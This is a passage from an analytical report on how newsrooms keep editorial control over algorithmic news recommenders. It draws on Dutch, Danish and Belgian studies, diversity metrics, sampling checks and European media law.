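Commercial measures often take priority even when everyone involved says they value journalism. Van Es and Nguyen investigated why at a leading Dutch online news platform that was trying to build recommendations around values. They held workshops and interviews with journalists, editors, chief editors and the technical team. People there still tended to prioritize technical aspects that fitted immediate business goals. Van Es and Nguyen found that the reasons were practical, and saw no ill intent or unwillingness to explore other values.

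Vrijenhoek's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, suggests what such practical reasons can be. Vrijenhoek notes that technical teams are often under pressure from the business side to produce quick results, and that researchers optimise for clicks partly because it is straightforward. The data for clicks already exists, as it did at MedieHuset. Measuring whether readers are well informed would require new data and a definition of "well informed", which people would probably disagree about. FD made the same kind of choice when it tested only freshness.

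A team can therefore end up with a commercial recommender without ever deciding that commerce matters most, by starting with whatever is ready and never adding the rest. Before it begins work on clicks, a newsroom could guard against this by setting a date for the first editorial measure.

Van Es and Nguyen also found that some of the people involved had reservations and misconceptions about recommenders. Their study has an advantage over most of the others because journalists took part directly. But the researchers helped with the work they were studying, and people may talk more about values when someone has organised a workshop on them. The study also covers only one platform, and its main participants were all insiders.

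### What it takes to adopt a diversity measure

Vrijenhoek's thesis is about diversity, which newsrooms often say they want from a recommender but find hard to define. Diversity can mean that readers hear from minorities, that political parties appear in proportion to their size, or that everyone knows about the same events. These aims can conflict, since a recommender can't give a neutral overview of the news while also giving extra space to under-represented voices. Each news organisation therefore has to decide what it means by diversity, because no supplier can sell a recommender that is simply "diverse".

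Her method turns that decision into four questions. What should the newsroom measure, such as topics or political parties? What should it compare the recommendations with? Does it want them to be close to that standard or far from it? Should articles higher on the list count for more? The software then calculates a divergence score, which is 0 when the recommendations match the standard exactly and 1 when they have nothing in common with it.

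The following constructed example compares the list of articles with everything the newspaper published that week. It scores the difference using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Vrijenhoek recommends, and ignores each article's position on the list.

| Selection | News | Sport | Entertainment | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything published | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Reader A's recommendations | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.10 |
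| Reader B's recommendations | 84% | 8% | 8% | 0.10 |
| Reader C's recommendations | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.61 |

The score correctly singles out reader C. But readers A and B get the same score, although A has lost most of the news and B gets almost nothing but news. Most editors would care a lot about that difference, and they would find "20% news" much easier to discuss than "0.10".

Vrijenhoek tested the approach at Ekstra Bladet in workshops where technical, editorial and business staff designed measures together. Many participants, especially those from editorial teams, found the scores hard to interpret. Sometimes a plain percentage of news was enough. Other measures depended on words that needed to be defined, such as "newsworthy", "niche" and "surprising". For some participants, the workshop was the first time they had spoken to colleagues from the other departments.

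From this and the rest of her research, Vrijenhoek draws several conditions for adopting such measures:

- All the departments concerned take part from the very beginning.
- The models are light and adaptable enough for developers to explain them to editors, and editors can control them.
- The business side has a reason to pay for the work, either a return on the investment or pressure from outside.
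- The organisation preferably develops the system itself, because bought software is unlikely to fit its particular needs.
- Staff can experiment and admit where the technology falls short, and they keep revising the measures together.

She warns that if an organisation ignores the first condition, the newsroom is more likely to block the system before it goes live. This veto is probably the strongest influence journalists have in any of these studies, but it is a poor way to design a system. By that stage the developers may have spent a year on it, and the newsroom can only accept or reject the whole of it. MedieHuset took this risk when it decided to show its journalists a finished product.

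The conditions are reasonable, but nobody has tested them by comparing organisations that meet them with others that don't. Small newsrooms will struggle to develop anything in-house. It is also unclear how much the measures would achieve. Vrijenhoek describes them as theoretical so far. She cites an experiment in which other researchers tested one of them and found at best small effects on readers' tolerance and political participation. She includes readers' views only to a limited extent because, she argues, newsrooms should first work out their own values.

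Her findings agree closely with those of the other researchers on the distance between departments and the need for lasting collaboration. However, the studies are not fully independent of one another. Hartley worked on both of the Danish ethnographies. Kasper Lindskow, head of innovation at Ekstra Bladet, gave access to both Hartley and Vrijenhoek, and one of Vrijenhoek's supervisors belongs to the Zurich–Amsterdam team. All the organisations are in northern or western Europe, where ideals of public service are strong. The Belgian fieldwork is the most useful check, because Burnier studied a different setting and came to a similar conclusion about journalists' weak position.

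Vrijenhoek's next step would be a dashboard where editors could give more weight to breaking news, personal relevance or diversity and immediately see how the recommendations change for a few example readers, such as whether one of them gets more news. Ideally, editors could then adjust the live system without going through the technical team. If clicks fell the day after an editor gave diversity more weight, the marketing department would probably want the old setting back, so the organisation would have to agree beforehand on who is allowed to change it.

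## When editorial control is real

A dashboard with a slider for breaking news gives editors formal control over the ranking. They have effective control only if moving the slider changes what readers see in the way the editors intended. If engineers have capped the slider's weight so low that no story ever changes place, the editors' control is only formal.

The EU's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) defines editorial responsibility as "the exercise of effective control" over both the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications. The definition doesn't include criteria for effective control, so a newsroom needs more practical tests to determine whether it has it.

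### Four tests

Four questions cover most of what can go wrong:

- Can editors see the pages that readers get, including what is missing from them?
- Do editors have the authority to change those pages, even if another department objects?
- Do they have time to do it while it still matters?
- Does the change have the effect they intended?

If the answer to any of these questions is clearly "no," control is mostly formal. An editor with full authority, for example, can't correct a page she knows nothing about. One person doesn't have to pass every test, though. A night reporter who spots a problem can phone an editor who has the authority to fix it.

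The chief editor at the Danish publisher MedieHuset complained that nobody could see what anyone was seeing, so his control failed on visibility. Authority is harder to judge from outside, because companies rarely forbid editors to have a say. *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in an Automated Media System* (van Drunen and Fechner, 2022) draws on interviews with seven people who managed or worked on news personalisation and six data journalists, in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Germany. One interviewee described a data science team that was firmly part of the engineering department. Its senior engineers wanted editorial input but didn't think it had to come from a senior person, because they considered personalisation a data science problem. A junior editor in that position can object to a decision but has little power to change it.

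At a commercial publisher in the same study, editorial staff who felt that the software was damaging "the soul of the newspaper" could declare a formal conflict and turn to a foundation that helps resolve such disputes. This gives staff real authority, but the process is better suited to disputes about whether to personalise the front page than about where to place a story on tonight's budget vote.

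Time is the main worry in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), for which Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries. They mostly discussed AI-written text, but an editor who checks recommendations faces much the same problem. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead work on responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, said that middle managers were already "super packed" with daily work when she had to ask them to take on AI governance. The Indian news site Scroll limited how much AI-assisted work its staff have to review because checking it tired them so much. Sharma also cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which efficiency was the most common measure of success with AI. A publisher that buys a recommender to save editors' time will be tempted to cut the time they spend checking it.

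The effect of a change is the easiest thing to test, because the newsroom can run the ranking for the same readers with and without it. Suppose an editor raises the news value of the surveillance ruling from 3 to 5, and the developers compare the results for 10,000 readers. If the ruling was among the first six stories for 2,100 of them before and 2,200 after, the rating has almost no effect. If the number rises to 7,000, the rating works, but the editor should still check which stories lost their places. If the ruling mostly displaced the budget vote, the result is probably not what she wanted.

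### The case against relying on overrides

Nearly every newsroom in Sharma's interviews regarded human oversight as its main safeguard for AI-generated content. On a front page, the simplest version of that safeguard is an editor who can pin, move or block a story. There is a fairly short argument that this isn't enough once the page is personalised:

1. A publisher answers for what it shows its readers.
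2. To answer for it, the publisher must be able to foresee it and change it.
3. A personalised page has more versions than any editor sees.
4. Overrides reach only what editors see.
5. Therefore, overrides alone do not enable a publisher to answer for a personalised page.

A manager at a large media company told van Drunen and Fechner that personalisation did not interfere with editorial autonomy, because the editorial staff still decided what to produce. The manager described the selection of what people see first as "more democratized and more put in the hands of the user". On this view, the publisher is responsible for the articles it produces, but not for the order in which readers see them, which is the readers' own responsibility.

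That argument is unconvincing because most readers haven't chosen their pages. They have only clicked on articles, and the company decided to turn those clicks into a ranking. Someone who opened five football stories last week didn't ask to miss news of the budget vote. Helberger and colleagues also hold the media responsible for how they use AI, but leave open whether the media are in a position to exercise that responsibility.

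**Must a publisher foresee what it answers for?** People often answer for things they did not foresee. A newspaper may have to pay damages for a libel that its editor-in-chief never read. But paying for harm is different from explaining a decision and making sure it doesn't happen again. The Media Freedom Act also separates the two, because its definition of editorial responsibility applies whether or not national law makes anyone liable. The premise that a publisher must foresee what it answers for is plausible when answering means explaining and correcting a decision, because an editor who can only say that the software made the decision has not explained it.

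Editors don't need to know every page in advance to foresee what a recommender will do. The editor of a printed newspaper hasn't read every line of tomorrow's edition, but knows roughly what each section will contain and who is in charge of it. For a recommender, it should be enough to foresee what kinds of page the software will build and to know, for instance, that no regular reader will miss the day's main story.

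News selection software can produce more versions of a page than an editor can check. If it fills six positions from a list of 30 stories, it can build 427,518,000 different pages (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25). Most of them will never appear, so the number of readers is a better guide to how many an editor would have to check. Aftenposten has about 700,000 users a day. If each user had one page, an editor who looked at a page every ten seconds for eight hours would see 2,880, or about 0.4% of the total.

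The premise is weaker where software personalises for groups. If a publisher sorts its readers into 12 groups and shows each group one page, an editor can look at all 12 pages in two minutes. Amedia groups its subscribers but also removes stories each one has already seen, so two people in the same group can still get different pages.

Overrides can reach pages that editors never see. A block removes an article from every version of the page, and an editor can pin the surveillance ruling for all readers without looking at any reader's page. The premise that overrides reach only what editors see is therefore false. It should be that an override can fix only a problem that somebody has noticed or anticipated.

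Editors can still override the software's choice of a single bad article, because one reader's complaint is enough to get it blocked everywhere. Such corrections help much less with problems that appear only across many pages. If the software shows women less sport, or rarely shows young readers stories about the city council, each page may still look reasonable. There is no article to block, and readers are unlikely to complain about stories they don't know they missed.

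A narrower version of the conclusion still holds. Overrides can deal with known individual mistakes, but they do not let a publisher take responsibility for patterns that nobody has noticed.

### Rules, ratings and samples

Editorial rules and journalists' ratings affect pages that editors never see, so the number of versions is no reason to give up on control. This is consistent with the argument, which is about relying on overrides alone.

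Rules and ratings both apply a judgement that somebody made earlier and that may no longer fit. A rule that guarantees every reader two hard-news stories stops working when reporters begin to tag celebrity trials as hard news, and somebody has to look at the pages to notice the problem. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the Responsible Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Journalism* (2024) state that turning professional values into code can never replace editorial oversight and control.

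An editor can look at a random sample of readers' pages. If a problem affects a share p of all pages, the chance that a sample of n pages contains at least one example is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 700,000 pages and ten seconds for each page in the sample, this gives:

| Share of pages with the problem | Pages affected | 50 pages (8 minutes) | 300 pages (50 minutes) | 3,000 pages (over 8 hours) |
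|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 7,000 | 39% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 700 | 5% | 26% | 95% |

A large newsroom can spare fifty minutes a day for these checks, which would usually find any problem that affects one reader in a hundred but would usually miss an offensive pairing of articles that only 700 people see. The figures in the table also depend on the editor recognising every problem in ten seconds, which is optimistic.

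Other problems show up only when someone counts across many outputs. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that you can't tell from one translated text whether a system uses male pronouns too often, but you can from 10,000. Kasper Lindskow, now head of AI at the Danish group JP/Politikens, similarly said that patterns appear when a person looks across the output rather than checking a single piece. Both were discussing generated text, but the point applies at least as well to selection. A dashboard could show how many of the 700,000 pages had the main story among the first six, broken down by readers' age and home town.

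Such a dashboard covers every reader but measures only what somebody thought to count, so a newsroom also needs the sample, which covers few readers but can reveal things the editor didn't expect. It also needs someone with the authority to act on the results.

### An editor who accepts every suggestion

Suppose the software proposes a new front page every hour, and for a month the editor approves each one without changes. The approval rate would be 100% whether the software was so good that there was nothing to correct or the editor had stopped looking.

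A newsroom can test whether an editor controls the page by slipping in some deliberately bad proposals, such as a page that leads with last week's storm warning, and making sure they can't reach readers. If she rejects 18 out of 20, she has control, even though she rarely uses it. If she rejects only two, her approval is a formality. A gentler method is to ask her to choose the top three stories before she sees the software's proposal, and then compare the lists.

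Editors may defer to the algorithm too readily. In a 2026 working paper described by the Reuters Institute, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for deferring to AI and leaving judgement and responsibility to it. In three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and became more confident as they did. The participants were not front-page editors with a professional reputation at stake, so the results may not carry over fully. But an editor on a long shift who has seen 200 good proposals in a row has plenty of reason to stop checking.

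The EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI strategy at Czech Television, questions how well this exception will work in practice, because it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets". An editor can just as easily approve a front page without looking at the stories on it.

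### An editor who overrides only to chase clicks

Another editor watches the live traffic figures and intervenes all day. Whenever the surveillance ruling reaches the top, she replaces it with the football transfer because more people will click on it. She can see the page, she has the authority and the time to change it, and her changes have the effect she intends.

She passes all four tests, but it would be odd to call this editorial control. A ranking by predicted clicks would have produced the same selection, so her professional judgement adds nothing to the page. The tests can show that a person is in charge of the software, but not that the person is applying journalistic standards.

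Readers' interest has always been part of news judgement, so a single decision to lead with football doesn't show whether an editor is in control. A long record of her overrides of the algorithm is more informative. If a click forecast predicts nearly all of them, and she can't give any other reason for them, the forecast effectively determines what goes on the page.

Her reason for doing it also matters. If her bonus depends on traffic, much of the control belongs to whoever designed the bonus. If nobody is pressing her and she believes that popular stories serve readers best, the judgement is her own, though many colleagues would call it a poor one. The law offers little help here, because the preamble to the Media Freedom Act recognises that private owners may set strategic goals and pursue growth and financial viability, which could easily include a traffic target.

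### Software trained on editors' past choices

A newsroom could also train software to predict where its own editors would place each story, much as Spangher and colleagues did. Every ranking would then be based on editors' decisions rather than clicks, but that alone would not show that the editors are in control.

But today's editors can't change the page just by adopting a new policy. Suppose the software already has two years of placements to learn from and gives each month equal weight. If the editors decide in January to give stories about surveillance more prominence, only one of the 25 months in the data, or 4%, will reflect the new policy by the end of the month, and only if they still place stories by hand. If the software fills 90% of the positions and its placements go back into the training data, most of the new data will reflect its own choices rather than the editors'.

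The software would also repeat the newsroom's past oversights. David Caswell, who worked at the BBC during the 2016 Brexit referendum, told the Reuters Institute that the newsroom had missed the anger of half the country because "we're all living inside the M25", the motorway around London. Software trained on that newsroom's choices would probably have kept stories about that anger off the front page for some time after editors noticed it.

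Editors' past choices can still be a better starting point than clicks. The editors' control over the result depends on how quickly they can correct it, so the newsroom should give them a direct way to do so, such as a rating that takes effect immediately instead of after the next round of training.

### What European law and guidelines require

Van Drunen and Fechner compared their interviews with the purposes of editorial independence in European media law. Independence is supposed to keep outsiders from manipulating the audience, leave the media free to decide how to inform the public, prevent concentrations of power and support a variety of voices. The interviewees generally considered all of these important, but put most weight on keeping outsiders from influencing the audience and on fulfilling their own role in society.

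The law has traditionally protected editorial control from outsiders such as governments, advertisers and dominant owners. Personalisation can move control to engineers, product owners and marketing staff in the same company, and the law offers much less protection against them. Van Drunen and Fechner suggest exploring rules that strengthen the newsroom's position against other departments. The Dutch Media Act already requires media organisations to have a contract setting out the editorial department's rights in relation to the publisher. Such a contract could give the department a right to be consulted early about algorithms.

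The study is small, and most of the people who described personalisation were in management. It also left out organisations whose editors play no part in automation, so it probably overstates how much influence newsrooms have.

Most of the EU's Media Freedom Act has applied since August 2025. It forbids member states to interfere in editorial decisions. Article 6 also requires companies that provide news to take measures "that they deem appropriate" to guarantee that editors can decide freely within the organisation's editorial line. The article doesn't mention recommenders, so a publisher can comply without an override button, a dashboard or an editor on the development team.

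The Act also leaves unclear which choices about a recommender it protects. It defines an editorial decision as one taken regularly, in connection with day-to-day operations, to exercise editorial responsibility. Choosing tonight's lead story clearly qualifies. An engineer's yearly adjustment to the weight of the news value may not, although it affects far more stories. The preamble supports a broader reading because it calls for respect for independence throughout the editorial process, but a court might not accept that reading.

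Another passage in the preamble is awkward for publishers who automate everything, because it says that large online platforms play a key role in organising content by algorithm but generally do not exercise editorial responsibility over it. Arranging articles by algorithm is evidently not enough to count as effective control. A newspaper is unlikely to lose its legal status as a media service, since it still commissions and edits its articles. But it would need more than a ranking algorithm to show that it controls its front page.

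The EU's strictest rules on recommenders, in the Digital Services Act, mostly don't apply to newspapers. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. Platforms that offer several ways of ordering content must let users switch easily between them.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines an "online platform" as a service that stores information from its users and distributes it to the public. A newspaper that recommends its own articles is not one, and a comments section need not make it one if the comments are clearly secondary to the news. If the publisher also ran a large site for readers' own blogs, the duty to explain how content is ranked could apply to that site. But the publisher could presumably meet this duty by honestly stating that its software ranks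 everything by predicted clicks, which would give editors no control.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, has guidelines that explicitly cover news recommenders. They come closest to the four tests but are not legally binding. Under them, adopting a recommender is an editorial decision for which one person, typically the editor-in-chief, should be clearly accountable. Editors should oversee both the results and the processes behind them. The news organisation should monitor the system regularly and, where it can, provide time and money for experiments. It should also appoint a "problem owner" with enough leverage to mediate between departments and steer the process.

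Readers should be able to adjust their profiles, choose between settings and switch personalisation off, and the publisher should regularly remind them that the service is personalised. The guidelines don't specify how many pages an editor should check or how much difference a rating should make. This is reasonable, because the numbers would have to vary with the size of the newsroom, but it means a publisher could follow the guidelines sincerely and still have ratings that have no effect.

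The guidelines are most concrete about bought software. Suppliers should give ample warning before they change a product, because even a small change can have large consequences for editorial autonomy. A checklist for buyers includes which values the supplier optimised the model for and whether the customer can easily adjust its output filters. According to CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, newsroom policies, however, tend to emphasise principles over practical guidance and rarely cover procurement, although the algorithms in bought tools may subtly influence editorial decisions.

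A contract can make such advice binding. One public service organisation that van Drunen and Fechner studied required in its supplier's contract that the tools reflect its editorial values and guidelines. Such a general clause would be hard to enforce if the two sides disagreed about whether a ranking reflected those values. A publisher could add requirements that are easier to check, such as access to the logs of what readers saw, 30 days' notice before any change to the weights, and a block that takes effect on every page within a minute.
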